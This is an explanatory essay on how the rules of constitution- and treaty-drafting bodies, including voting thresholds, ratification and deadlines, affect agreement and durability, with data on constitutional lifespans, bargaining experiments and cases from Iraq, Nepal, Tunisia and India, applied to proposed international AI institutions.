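# How the procedures of constitution-drafting bodies affect agreement and durability, and what this means for international AI institutions

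## How constitutions and founding treaties are drafted

A constitution is the law that sets up a state's institutions and divides power among them. Most countries require more than an ordinary majority to change it. The counterpart for an international organisation is its founding treaty, an agreement between states that creates the organisation and fixes its powers. A drafting body is any assembly, convention or conference that writes such a text. Its members may face a deadline, and they must meet a threshold, the minimum share of votes needed to approve a clause or the whole text. They debate in public or in private, and someone else usually has to accept the finished text before it binds anyone. These rules affect how readily the drafters agree and how long their text lasts.

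Researchers and some governments want new international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI). China, for example, wants a World AI Cooperation Organization. An institution that can bind states would need a founding treaty, and states have written few treaties about AI. Most of the evidence on drafting procedures comes from constitutions, which people have been writing for more than two centuries.

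Much of the vocabulary for studying constitution-making comes from the social scientist Jon Elster, whose *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) counts at least seven waves of constitution-writing since the late eighteenth century. New constitutions almost always follow a crisis, such as a lost war, a revolution, the collapse of a regime or the birth of a state. Sweden's 1974 constitution, prepared over nearly two decades under no particular pressure, is a rare exception. Elster draws his cases from Europe and North America because, he says, he knows too little about Asia, Africa and Latin America, so his generalisations deserve some caution.

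### The steps

*The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* (Elster 2015) lists the stages of writing a constitution: convening an assembly, selecting its delegates, drafting and adopting a text, and sometimes ratifying it. In 1787 the Continental Congress called a convention in Philadelphia with a mandate to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. State legislatures chose nearly all the delegates. The delegates set their own procedure, including one vote for each state, then drafted and adopted a text and sent it out for ratification.

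Treaties go through the same stages. For example, in December 1966 the United Nations General Assembly decided to convene a conference to consider the law of treaties and put the results into a convention. The Dutch official edition, the United Nations' *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969), reprints this mandate. Delegates met in Vienna for two months in 1968 and six weeks in 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. The resulting treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), entered into force on 27 January 1980.

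More than ten years can pass between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force because these are separate steps. Adoption, as the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines it, is the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed text, but it does not bind anyone. Ratification is the later step by which voters, a legislature or a state accepts the text as binding. A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it, usually after a set number have done so. If the drafters set no condition for entry into force, the Vienna Convention requires every state that took part in the negotiation to consent first. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must still not defeat the treaty's purpose.

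Amendment repeats the sequence on a smaller scale, but constitutional and treaty amendments differ greatly in whom they bind. An amendment to a national constitution applies to everyone in the country, including those who voted against it. Under the Vienna Convention's default, a treaty amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it. Drafters can override that default, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that under some treaties an amendment binds every party once it enters into force.

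### Who does the drafting

Elster, Gargarella and colleagues point out in *Constituent Assemblies* that, sham constitutions aside, elected assemblies have made every modern constitution except France's of 1958. Unelected bodies or informal groups have often prepared the text beforehand. Whether the members of an elected assembly have another job matters a good deal.

Some countries elect an assembly to draft their constitution. Italy did so in 1946, by proportional representation. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes the assembly's work over 18 months and more than 170 sittings. A commission of 75 deputies split into three groups to cover the rights and duties of citizens, the organisation of the state, and economic and social relations. A committee of 18 then combined their articles into one draft.

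Elsewhere the sitting legislature writes the constitution alongside its ordinary business, as parliaments did across Eastern Europe after 1989. Elster distrusts this arrangement because the parliament can give itself a large role. The Eastern European cases mostly support him. Poland and Romania had two-chamber parliaments and wrote two-chamber constitutions, while Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria had one chamber and kept one. Most of these parliaments also gave themselves generous powers to amend the constitution later. But several created strong constitutional courts, which a self-serving parliament had no reason to do, and Elster offers the idea as a conjecture based on a few countries in one region. He still firmly recommends that a specially convened assembly write the constitution and that legislatures not have a central place in ratification.

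A regional convention brings together parliamentarians and government representatives. The standard case is the European Convention of 2002 and 2003, which drafted a constitutional treaty for the European Union. Kleine and Risse (2005) ask how it adopted a single text with no issues left unresolved, when the intergovernmental conferences at Amsterdam and Nice had failed to do so. Earlier studies attributed this success to the new participants and the issues at stake, and held that governments still bargained over whatever mattered most. Kleine and Risse object that these studies treated any negotiation between governments as bargaining, and so risked missing cases in which governments persuaded one another. Their objection is fair, but it rests on one convention.

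Founding treaties usually come from a diplomatic conference, where the participants are states and the delegates speak for their governments. Delegates normally need "full powers", a document that names them as their state's representative, unless their office or accreditation already gives them that authority, as a foreign minister's office does. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

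### Constraints from before and after

Elster distinguishes two kinds of constraint on a drafting body. Upstream constraints come from those who set the body up, before it starts to deliberate. Downstream constraints come from whoever must approve the text afterwards, because drafters who know the approvers' preferences will not propose something that is bound to fail.

He illustrates this with three assemblies. The Continental Congress wanted the Philadelphia convention to propose amendments to the Articles of Confederation, and Delaware's legislature told its delegates to insist on equal votes for all states. In France in 1789, many delegates arrived with instructions to defend an absolute royal veto, and the King himself claimed the right to veto the constitution. In West Germany in 1949, the occupying powers demanded a decentralised state and kept the right to approve the constitution.

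Elster chose these three assemblies because they were unusually constrained, yet each largely got its way. The Philadelphia delegates wrote a whole new constitution, sent it to state conventions instead of the legislatures, and asked for ratification by nine states, although their instructions required all thirteen. The French assembly set aside the instructions on the veto and on voting by estate. The Germans, helped by Western alarm at the 1948 Communist coup in Prague, resisted some of the decentralisation and replaced a referendum with ratification by the state legislatures. Elster argues that the old regime is part of the problem an assembly meets to solve, so its members feel little duty to obey that regime. In a later chapter he writes that constituent assemblies "believe themselves to be omnipotent once they come into being".

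Treaty drafters probably have less freedom from the authority that appointed them than constitution drafters do. A government instructs its delegates, can recall them, and afterwards takes part in deciding whether to ratify, so it has authority over them before, during and after the drafting. A conference can no doubt stretch the mandate in the resolution that convened it, but individual delegates have much less room to depart from their governments' instructions.

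### Arguing and bargaining

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, distinguishes between arguing, in which people who want an agreement try to persuade one another with reasons, and bargaining, in which they exchange threats and promises. Damele explains that an argument has to be valid, while a threat has to be credible.

At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia on 30 June 1787, Gunning Bedford, speaking for the small states, said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Five days later Gouverneur Morris replied that the country must unite, and "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will". Both sides later recast these threats as warnings. A warning describes what will happen whatever the speaker does, so it sounds less coercive than a threat to act, even where it has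 the same effect. Polish government negotiators also used a warning in 1989, when they told the opposition that going too far might bring in the Soviet army, which neither side wanted.

Parties can also use arguments to serve their interests. Large parties benefit from majority voting but defend it as a way to get stable government, while small parties defend proportional voting as a way to get fair representation. Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, calls the pressure to sound impartial "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He does not conclude that all talk of the public good is a disguise, because nobody would gain by appealing to it if nobody cared about it.

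Most agreements mix the two. In the Italian assembly, the Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble, and the left refused. The Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro settled on describing the family as a "natural society", a phrase each side could read as it liked, and Togliatti instructed his deputies on how to vote so that it would pass. Damele counts this as vote-trading, but the vague wording contributed as much to the agreement as the trade did.

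Bargaining power often comes from outside the drafting body. In 1789 it came from royal troops near Versailles and crowds in Paris. It also depends on what happens if the body fails to agree in time. A party that can easily accept that outcome can hold out for more. At a conference on AI, a state whose companies could keep building powerful systems without a treaty would be in that position.

### The default rule for treaty conferences

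Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adopting a treaty text generally requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing it up. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule.

Conferences ordinarily exclude abstentions when they count states "present and voting". Suppose 150 states attend and 30 abstain. Of the 120 that vote, 80 can adopt the text. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can keep a text from reaching the threshold, is 41. Changing the voting rule also takes 80 votes. A conference may change it to consensus, under which a text is adopted without a vote if no participant formally objects, so any one participant can block it.

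The two-thirds default in Article 9 has two limits that matter for a new organisation. First, Article 5 extends the Convention to founding treaties, but when states adopt a treaty within an existing organisation, that organisation's own rules take priority. An AI treaty negotiated within the United Nations system might therefore never come under the default. Second, the Convention does not define "international conference", and when only a few governments negotiate a text among themselves, the general rule of unanimity is the natural one to apply.

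### Where nations and states part company

Evidence from constitutions is useful for treaties only up to a point, partly because treaties depend on consent. A national constitution, once in effect, binds even the people who opposed it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. The Convention itself has 119 parties by the United Nations' count, well short of the number of states in the world. A two-thirds vote at a conference therefore settles a treaty's text but not which states it will bind, since a government whose delegates were outvoted can decline to ratify.

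States can join a treaty on special terms, whereas citizens cannot opt out of parts of a constitution. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may ratify with a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a clause for that state, as long as the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose. A reservation to an organisation's founding treaty normally needs that organisation's acceptance.

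States can also leave many treaties under a withdrawal clause, often with short notice. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. The *Treaty Handbook* cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause, as a case where the Secretary-General thought a state could withdraw only under those rules or with the consent of all parties. Most treaties therefore give states a lawful way to leave, which a region trying to leave a country seldom has.

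The most capable AI systems come from a few states, chiefly the United States and China, but a conference under Article 9 gives each state one vote whether or not it has an AI industry. A large majority could therefore adopt strict rules over the objections of the states where the systems are built. If those states then declined to join, the rules would apply mainly to countries with little AI to regulate.

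Federations faced a milder version of this. In Czechoslovakia the Slovaks, a third of the population, secured half the seats on the constitutional court. At Philadelphia the small states had equal votes in the convention and won equal votes in the Senate. In both cases the pressure came from small members who feared being outvoted, and the large members could not easily do without a union. But the largest players in AI may be content to stay outside an international institution.

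### Writing the treaty and running the organisation

The rules for writing a founding treaty can differ completely from the rules the new organisation later uses to make decisions. An annex to the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 allots votes to the producing countries, and the conditions for entry into force refer to their shares of that total. Article 9, by contrast, counts every state once. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer left the parties to approve a procedure later for dealing with countries that break its rules, which they did in Copenhagen in 1992.

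The distinction also explains how an organisation can bind a state that votes against a decision. The state consented to majority decisions when it ratified the founding treaty, so it need not consent to each one. Governments know this, and those that fear losing later votes will fight over the voting clause during drafting. The drafting rule can then shape the operating rule. James Wilson of Pennsylvania raised this problem at the Constitutional Convention in 1787. He objected that a committee formed to find a compromise on the upper house would decide by the same voting rule that was in dispute, but the committee went ahead.

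How much the operating rule matters depends on what the organisation is for. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies by function:

- building scientific consensus, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
- building political consensus and setting norms;
- coordinating policy and regulation;
- enforcing standards or restrictions;
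- stabilisation and emergency response;
- joint international research;
- distributing the benefits of AI or access to it.

The review leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by simple majority, and it warns that states have recently preferred extending existing norms and institutions to creating new ones. A scientific panel can work by consensus because its reports are not binding, so a government that disagrees loses little by letting one through. An enforcement body will struggle to do its job if it needs the agreement of the state it is enforcing against.

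## How speed and durability are measured

Judging a drafting rule requires measuring how long the drafting body took to reach agreement and how long its text then lasted. Researchers have to decide when drafting began, what counts as a new constitution and how to treat constitutions still in force, and these decisions can double the measured time.

Most durability figures come from one team, the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg. They set out to list every constitution that an independent state has adopted since 1789. An early draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2006) lists 736. The revised version (2007) lists 792, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. By 2009 the list had grown to 935.

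The team treats a change as an amendment if the drafters follow the existing constitution's own amending procedure, and as a replacement if they do not. The United States Constitution therefore counts as a replacement of the Articles of Confederation. The rule sometimes misclassifies changes. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. But the rule mostly separates large changes from small ones. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation with the preceding constitution is 0.98 for amended constitutions and only 0.53 for replacements.

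Small changes can together transform a constitution. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) cites a count of 316 amendments, made in 67 separate years since 1814. These amendments turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system, but the data record one constitution throughout.

### Nine years or nineteen

According to the publisher's description of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of constitutions last more than nine years. But the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, carries the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine".

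The most likely explanation is how constitutions still in force are treated. Suppose, for example, that three of five constitutions lasted 3, 9 and 19 years before being replaced, and the other two are still in force at ages 10 and 40. The median lifespan of the three that ended is 9 years, but this leaves out the two still in force, one of which has already lasted longer than all the others.

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, counts constitutions still in force for as long as they have been observed. Of five constitutions, one ends at age 3, leaving 80 per cent. One of the remaining four ends at age 9, leaving three-quarters of the 80 per cent, or 60 per cent. The constitution aged 10, which is still in force, then drops out of the calculation because nobody knows how long it will last. One of the last two ends at age 19, which takes survival below half for the first time,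 to 30 per cent.

Published estimates of how long constitutions last are higher when they adjust for constitutions still in force. In 2006 Elkins and colleagues gave a median of eight years, apparently without this adjustment. A year later, with the adjustment, they estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18. The figures of nine and nineteen years look like updates of this pair, although "nine" could be a misprint. Later writers often call nineteen an average; Ginsburg and Melton describe it as the "average predicted age at death". Nineteen is the better guide for drafters because the lower figure excludes the constitutions that have survived.

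A single worldwide figure also hides large regional differences. In the 2007 data, constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. In November 2025 Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, used the team's later data to calculate mean observed lifespans of 43 years for Western Europe and North America, 52 for Oceania and 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean. The 43-year mean is higher than the 2007 figure for Western Europe partly because Jones adds the United States and Canada and dates Britain's constitution to 1689, whereas the 2007 sample excludes Britain. No country in that group has written a new constitution this century, so the existing ones have also grown older.

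The two sources differ on whether constitutions have become shorter-lived. Elkins and colleagues found that lifespans averaged 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since, and the decline remained after they allowed for other factors. Jones found that in Latin America and the Caribbean, constitutions written after 1945 have mostly lasted longer than earlier ones. Both could be right, since Jones did not cover Africa, where most constitutions are recent and short-lived.

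### The yearly risk of replacement

To compare constitutions of different ages, the team estimates a hazard rate, which is the share of constitutions reaching a given age that end within the next year. If 1,000 constitutions reach age ten and 36 of them end before age eleven, the hazard rate at age ten is 3.6 per cent.

If a constitution had a 3.6 per cent chance of ending each year, whatever its age, then of 1,000 new constitutions, 964 would be in force after one year, 929 after two, about 693 after ten and just under 500 after nineteen. A typical life of nineteen years therefore corresponds to an annual risk of about one in 28.

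The actual risk that a constitution will end varies with its age. In the 2007 estimates, about 7 per cent of constitutions ended before age two, and the risk peaked near ages ten and thirty-five and stabilised only around fifty. Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, reported a single peak of roughly 27 per 1,000 at age fifteen and a decline to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. This curve has much the same shape as the divorce rate among Norwegian couples.

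These later numbers do not fit a typical life of nineteen years. If the risk never rose above 27 per 1,000, about 59 per cent of constitutions would still be in force after nineteen years. The two figures probably come from different calculations. The peak in risk at thirty-five years also disappeared between versions. It seems safe to say only that the risk is high in the first two decades and lower by the fifth decade.

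The team then estimates how much each feature of a constitution or its surroundings multiplies the yearly risk, a number called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 would cut a risk of 3.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent and lengthen the typical life from 19 years to about 38.

### What goes with a longer life

Ginsburg and Melton name three design features that go with longer life: inclusion, flexibility and specificity.

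Inclusion means that citizens and interest groups take part in making the constitution and in governing under it. The theory is that people who know a constitution and feel attached to it will act together against a leader who breaks it. In the 2007 estimates, constitutions that the public ratified, through a referendum or an elected convention, lasted longer than other constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies. In the 2009 estimates, life expectancy ranged from 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions to 69 for the most inclusive.

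Flexibility means ease of change, through amendment or through courts that reinterpret the text. It had the largest effects in the 2007 study. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. These figures correspond to average yearly risks of ending of about 0.7 and 4 per cent.

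To measure ease of amendment, Elkins and colleagues first estimated how often countries amend their constitutions under different procedures, holding other conditions constant, and then used the predicted rate as the measure. A simple count of amendments would not have worked, because the pressures that lead to amendment also lead to replacement. The margins of error in the second step do not account for uncertainty in the first, so the result is less precise than it looks.

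The case for specificity, meaning detail and breadth of coverage, is weaker. In 2007 the team expected long constitutions to adapt badly and so end sooner, but found that they lasted slightly longer. To explain this result, Ginsburg and Melton have since suggested that detail makes a text clearer in a crisis and gives powerful groups a stake in it. They also point out that drafters who could agree on details probably already trusted one another. If so, that trust may have kept the constitution in force, and a drafting body could not get the same benefit by writing more.

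Defeat in war, coups and the adoption of a new constitution in a neighboring country also raised the risk of replacement in the 2007 estimates. Some constitutions don't fit the model. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) observe that the United States Constitution has none of the three features in abundance, and compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked past the age of 117 and died at 122.

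### How long drafting takes

There is much less evidence on speed. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) drew a random sample of 150 constitutions written since 1789 and could date the start and finish of 148. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 months. The standard deviation was 22 months because a few cases took very long.

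Myanmar's 2008 constitution took 17 years. In Romania, a new cabinet took office on 12 February 1938 and announced that it would have a constitution drafted. It published a text on 21 February and held a referendum under a state of siege on 24 February, and the king promulgated the constitution on 27 February.

These times depend on the start and end dates chosen. The researchers counted from an official announcement where they could find one, and otherwise from the election of the drafting body, its first meeting or some later sign. Private talks before the announcement do not count, so a settlement that party leaders negotiated in advance will look quick. The count ends at promulgation, so it also includes any time spent on ratification. The median of 10 months is therefore a poor guide to how long delegates need to agree on a text.

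Ginsburg and colleagues did not test whether the speed of drafting affects durability. They observe anecdotally that the very fastest and slowest processes seem to occur in non-democracies. They write that there is "much speculation but relatively little evidence" about the effects of process in general.

The team found that about half of new constitutions came into being within three years of a war, coup, economic crisis, change of regime or similar shock. This is far fewer than Elster suggests when he says that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis.

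Elster suspected that parliaments write themselves generous powers when they draft constitutions. Ginsburg and colleagues scored constitutions by the share of 21 possible powers that the text gives the legislature. Constitutions from specially elected assemblies averaged 0.38 and those from sitting legislatures 0.37, a difference that could easily be chance. Constitutions that came mainly from the executive averaged 0.30, significantly lower. A country that already favours strong parliaments would be likely to let its parliament do the drafting, which should have raised the legislatures' score. Finding no gap despite this is fairly good evidence against Elster's conjecture, though assembly members may have had the same motive if they expected to sit in the next parliament.

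### Why a correlation can mislead

Countries choose their drafting rules for reasons that also affect how long the constitution lasts. In a hypothetical set of 200 countries, 100 have a bitter internal conflict and 100 do not. Of the divided countries, 80 adopt a high threshold to reassure minorities, while only 20 of the others do. If 60 per cent of constitutions collapse within twenty years in divided countries and 20 per cent elsewhere, whatever the threshold, then 52 of the 100 constitutions with a high threshold collapse, against 28 of the 100 with a low one. The threshold appears to nearly double the failure rate, although it has no effect.

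This is confounding, which can make a rule look harmful, as here, or helpful. Ginsburg and colleagues found that constitutions that went to a referendum contain more rights, but they warn that leaders may have agreed privately to democratise and then chosen both the referendum and the rights. Crises can confound studies of speed in the same way. A government facing a revolt may rush its constitution and then fall to the same revolt, and a comparison of drafting times would make the rush look like the cause.

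The usual remedy is to compare cases that are alike in other respects. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, another chapter of the book, aim to separate the effect of a constitution's design from that of its environment. For example, constitutions adopted under foreign military occupation end sooner than others, but Ginsburg and colleagues report that the difference disappears once the analysis allows for other factors.

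But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) added geography, diversity and historical legacies to the team's model because little was known about how these long-term conditions affect durability. Nobody has a good measure of how much the delegates trusted one another when they first met, though that trust may matter more than any of the rules.

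The team's list also leaves out drafting bodies that broke up without a text, because it contains only constitutions that came into force. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, keeps a database on constitution-making in conflict-affected countries, which it updates as processes conclude with the adoption of a constitution or an amendment. Processes that end without adoption may therefore be missing from the database too.

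These omissions make strict rules look more successful than they are. Suppose that 100 drafting bodies use a strict rule, 40 of them finish, and 30 of the resulting constitutions last twenty years. Another 100 use a lenient rule, 90 finish, and 54 of the constitutions last that long. Among finished constitutions, the success rate is 75 per cent under the strict rule and 60 per cent under the lenient one. Among all drafting bodies, it is 30 per cent and 54 per cent. Anyone choosing a rule for a new drafting body needs the second comparison, but the existing data allow only the first.

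### Lasting without being followed

A constitution can stay in force for decades while the government ignores much of it. Mexico's constitution dates from 1917, but Elkins and colleagues note that political practice did not match it until the 1940s and that real political competition came only with amendments in the 1990s. They still count it as continuously in force since 1917, because they measure formal status, not compliance. They chose this definition for its clarity and concede that it may be too formal. Other researchers have since begun to score compliance separately, by comparing the rights a constitution promises with ratings of actual practice.

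The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2007, more than any other country, and remained authoritarian under nearly all of them. Chile returned to democracy and still uses the constitution that General Pinochet commissioned, though with many amendments. The number of constitutions a country has had is therefore a poor measure of how often its politics have changed.

Lifespan is an even less adequate measure of durability for international organisations than for constitutions. When a country replaces its constitution, the new one usually binds the same population from a known date. But an international organisation can stop meeting while its founding treaty remains in force, or carry on after important members have withdrawn. A study that counted only dissolutions would treat both as survival, so an AI organisation that kept its treaty and staff after the United States or China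 left would still count as durable.

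## Deadlines

Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount found that constitutions take a median of ten months to write, but a few take many years. Whoever sets up a drafting body can try to control the drafting time with a deadline. A deadline needs a date, a fallback if the drafters fail to agree in time, and a rule about who may extend it. The fallback and the extension rule often affect the result more than the date does.

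A deadline speeds up agreement by making delay riskier. Without one, a party that dislikes the current offer can wait for a better one and lose little. As the deadline approaches, each further refusal makes the fallback more likely, so every side has more reason to give way. But every side also has a reason to save its concessions for the end, because the others can accept an early concession and ask for another. Concessions therefore tend to bunch in the last days or hours, which economists call the deadline effect.

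*Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) gives several explanations from economic theory for why parties often agree only just before a deadline. Whoever can make the last offer can force the others to choose between that offer and nothing. A party in a strong position may hold out to prove its strength. A party that has rejected an offer may also have committed itself not to accept anything worse, which is a common problem for politicians who negotiate in front of their voters. Late agreement is also common in litigation: in one sample of civil cases cited in the paper, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

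### A three-round example

Suppose A and B are dividing a total that shrinks while they argue. In round one, A proposes a split of 100. If B refuses, B proposes a split of 90 in round two. If A refuses, A proposes a split of 80 in round three. If B refuses again, the deadline passes and the fallback applies. Both know these rules in advance, both want as much as they can get, and each accepts an offer equal to what they would get by refusing.

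We can solve this by starting with the last round. If failure leaves both with nothing, B gains nothing by refusing in round three, so A offers B nothing and keeps 80. In round two B knows that A can get 80 by waiting, so B has to offer A 80 and keeps the remaining 10. In round one A knows that B can get 10 by waiting, so A offers B 10 and keeps 90, and they settle immediately.

Now suppose that failure gives B 30 and still leaves A with nothing. In round three A has to offer B 30 and keeps 50. In round two B has to offer A 50 and keeps 40. In round one A offers B 40 and keeps 60.

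| Round | Who proposes | Total | Split if failure leaves both with nothing | Split if failure gives B 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 80 | A 80, B 0 | A 50, B 30 |
| 2 | B | 90 | A 80, B 10 | A 50, B 40 |
| 1 | A | 100 | A 90, B 10 | A 60, B 40 |

Both versions have the same deadline, totals and order of proposals. B's better fallback alone moves 30 from A to B, although the parties never use it. Giving A the fallback of 30 instead would have changed nothing, because A already gets more than that by making the last offer.

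An extension can matter even more. If there is a fourth round in which B proposes a split of 70, and failure again leaves both with nothing, B would keep all 70 in that round. A therefore has to offer B 70 in round three and keeps 10. B then offers A 10 in round two and keeps 80, so A has to offer B 80 in round one and keeps 20. The extra round cuts A's share from 90 to 20 and raises B's from 10 to 80. A will oppose the extension, B will strongly favor it, and whoever can grant it largely decides the outcome.

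No constitutional assembly has two parties, a fixed order of speaking and a known total. Real people also bargain less ruthlessly than A and B, and laboratory experiments give some idea of how much less.

### What happens in the laboratory

In an early experiment, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) let pairs bargain freely until time ran out, and many agreements came very near the end. Gneezy and colleagues note that the terms of the agreements varied much more with the details of the bargaining than this bunching did. The results left open whether people were using the deadline strategically or just needed the time.

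Gneezy and colleagues designed a game in which theory makes opposite predictions with and without a deadline. Two players have 25 tokens to divide, each worth five cents. The proposer offers the responder some of the tokens. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave the proposer to choose between raising the offer by at least one token and walking away, in which case neither gets anything. If both care only about money, then without a deadline the responder should refuse until the offer reaches 24, because the proposer will always prefer raising it to getting nothing. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second, when the responder has no time to ask for more, and offer a single token.

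Ninety-six people, mostly students in Boston, each played 25 games with changing partners. Some had no time limit, some had three minutes and some had one minute.

| Time limit | Games | Games that ended in agreement | Average accepted offer, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 262 (87%) | 13.34 |
| Three minutes | 450 | 359 (80%) | 11.48 |
| One minute | 450 | 351 (78%) | 10.52 |

The deadline shifted the split in the proposer's favour, but by much less than theory predicts. Proposers did wait for the deadline. Without a limit, 42 per cent of agreements came in the first 40 seconds, while under the one-minute limit, 87.5 per cent came in the last ten seconds. Under the three-minute limit, the final offer came about a minute later on average than with no limit. A generous deadline can therefore make talks last longer, because it gives one side a reason to wait.

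Deadlines also made failure more common. Counting each failed game as zero, proposers averaged about 10.2 tokens a game with no limit and 11.3 with a one-minute limit, while responders fell from about 11.7 to 8.2. Together, the pairs lost about 2.4 tokens a game because more of them ran out of time or walked away.

In a second version of the game, the proposer could switch from one responder to another. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute limit, falling to 7.07 in the last five games as proposers learned to wait. Almost every game ended in a deal. A large party in an assembly can often choose which smaller party to satisfy, so it is in a similar position as the deadline approaches, and the party it passes over gets nothing.

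Other studies give conflicting results on whether time pressure helps people agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier studies, found that high pressure made negotiators concede more and made agreement more likely. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, tighter limits left concessions about the same and led to more failures, especially between pairs whose first proposals were far apart. The results may conflict because the 1998 study combined different kinds of time pressure, and a growing penalty for delay does not cut negotiators off in the middle of an offer as a hard deadline does. The 1998 study also found that pressure changed negotiators' behaviour less when the talks were complex or the opponent was inflexible. Constitutional and treaty talks are usually complex and often include an inflexible party, so the finding that pressure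 makes agreement more likely probably applies least to them.

### Iraq's fifteenth of August

Iraqis elected a 275-member National Assembly on 30 January 2005. Under the interim constitution, which the United States had largely imposed, the assembly had to approve a draft by 15 August so that the country could vote on it on 15 October. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraqi Constitution Panel Fails to Deliver a Draft*, politicians took three months after the election to form a government and spent further weeks looking for a way to involve more Sunni Arabs. Many Sunni Arab groups had stayed out of the election, so Sunni Arabs had few seats.

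Iraq's interim constitution allowed a six-month extension if the assembly asked for it by 1 August. Nathan Brown (2005), an expert on Arab constitutions at the Carnegie Endowment, urged Iraq to use it, arguing that the political reasons for the August deadline had mostly gone. According to The NewStandard, lawmakers let the 1 August cutoff pass, partly because of diplomatic pressure from Washington. After that, failure to produce a draft was supposed to lead to the assembly's dissolution and new elections.

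Within 20 minutes of midnight on 15 August 2005, Iraq's assembly voted for seven more days to complete the draft constitution, according to *One-Week Extension Granted for Iraqi Constitution* (2005) by DVIDS, the American military's media service. When the week ran out, negotiators set another date, 25 August, which *Make or Break for the Iraqi Constitution* (Gardiner and Hulsman, 2005) called final. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said the first extension was legal, though it came two weeks after the last day for requesting one.

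Iraq missed its deadline by only a few days, and the October referendum went ahead on time. The Sunni Arabs' best alternative to a bad draft was new elections, in which they would have taken part and won more seats. That alternative was never really available, because the Shia and Kurdish parties controlled the assembly and could avoid dissolution by voting themselves a few more days. This is the four-round example again, with the majority controlling the extra round.

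Peter Galbraith, a former American ambassador who was in Iraq at the time, complained that "there wasn't time to work out the differences". The August deadline was only partly to blame for the exclusion of Sunni groups, who had announced their boycott in November 2004, long before drafting began, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes in *Draft Constitution Gained, but an Important Opportunity Was Lost*. But the deadline removed most of the time in which the others might have repaired the damage. USIP reports that at the end of August Sunni groups still opposed the draft despite efforts to appease them, as did the parties of Ayad Allawi and Moqtada al-Sadr, some women's groups and some ethnic minorities.

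### Nepal, Tunisia and India

Nepal's first constituent assembly, elected in 2008, repeatedly extended its own term and then dissolved without a constitution. A second assembly completed one in 2015. Republica's *Constitution drafting in Nepal*, written as one of the assembly's 28 May deadlines approached, describes the parties as still divided over federalism and the form of government, and predicts more "blaming and bargaining" as the date neared.

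The members of Nepal's assembly decided on their own extensions, and each extension kept them in office. After the first, every party had reason to expect another and so had little reason to concede. Melbourne Law School's *Managing Deadlines* later cited Nepal as a cautionary tale for Chile, whose convention could extend its nine-month term by only three months without a further constitutional change.

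Before the 2011 election, Tunisia's main parties promised that the new assembly would finish the constitution within a year, but it took more than two. The promise did not specify what would happen if the assembly missed the deadline, so the parties suffered little more than embarrassment when it did. They used the extra time to settle their worst disputes, and in 2014 the assembly adopted the constitution almost unanimously.

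India's constituent assembly worked from 1946 to 1949 without a binding deadline. One party, the Indian National Congress, held most of the seats, so nobody could gain much by stalling. A deadline makes little difference where one party can pass the text by itself.

Iraq was the quickest of the four, taking about seven months from the election, and the only one with a deadline that both its leaders and a powerful outsider badly wanted to meet. This fits the idea that deadlines speed up drafting when missing them has serious consequences. But it is hard to say how much the deadline helped, since seven months is not far below the usual ten.

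### Does a deadline shorten a text's life?

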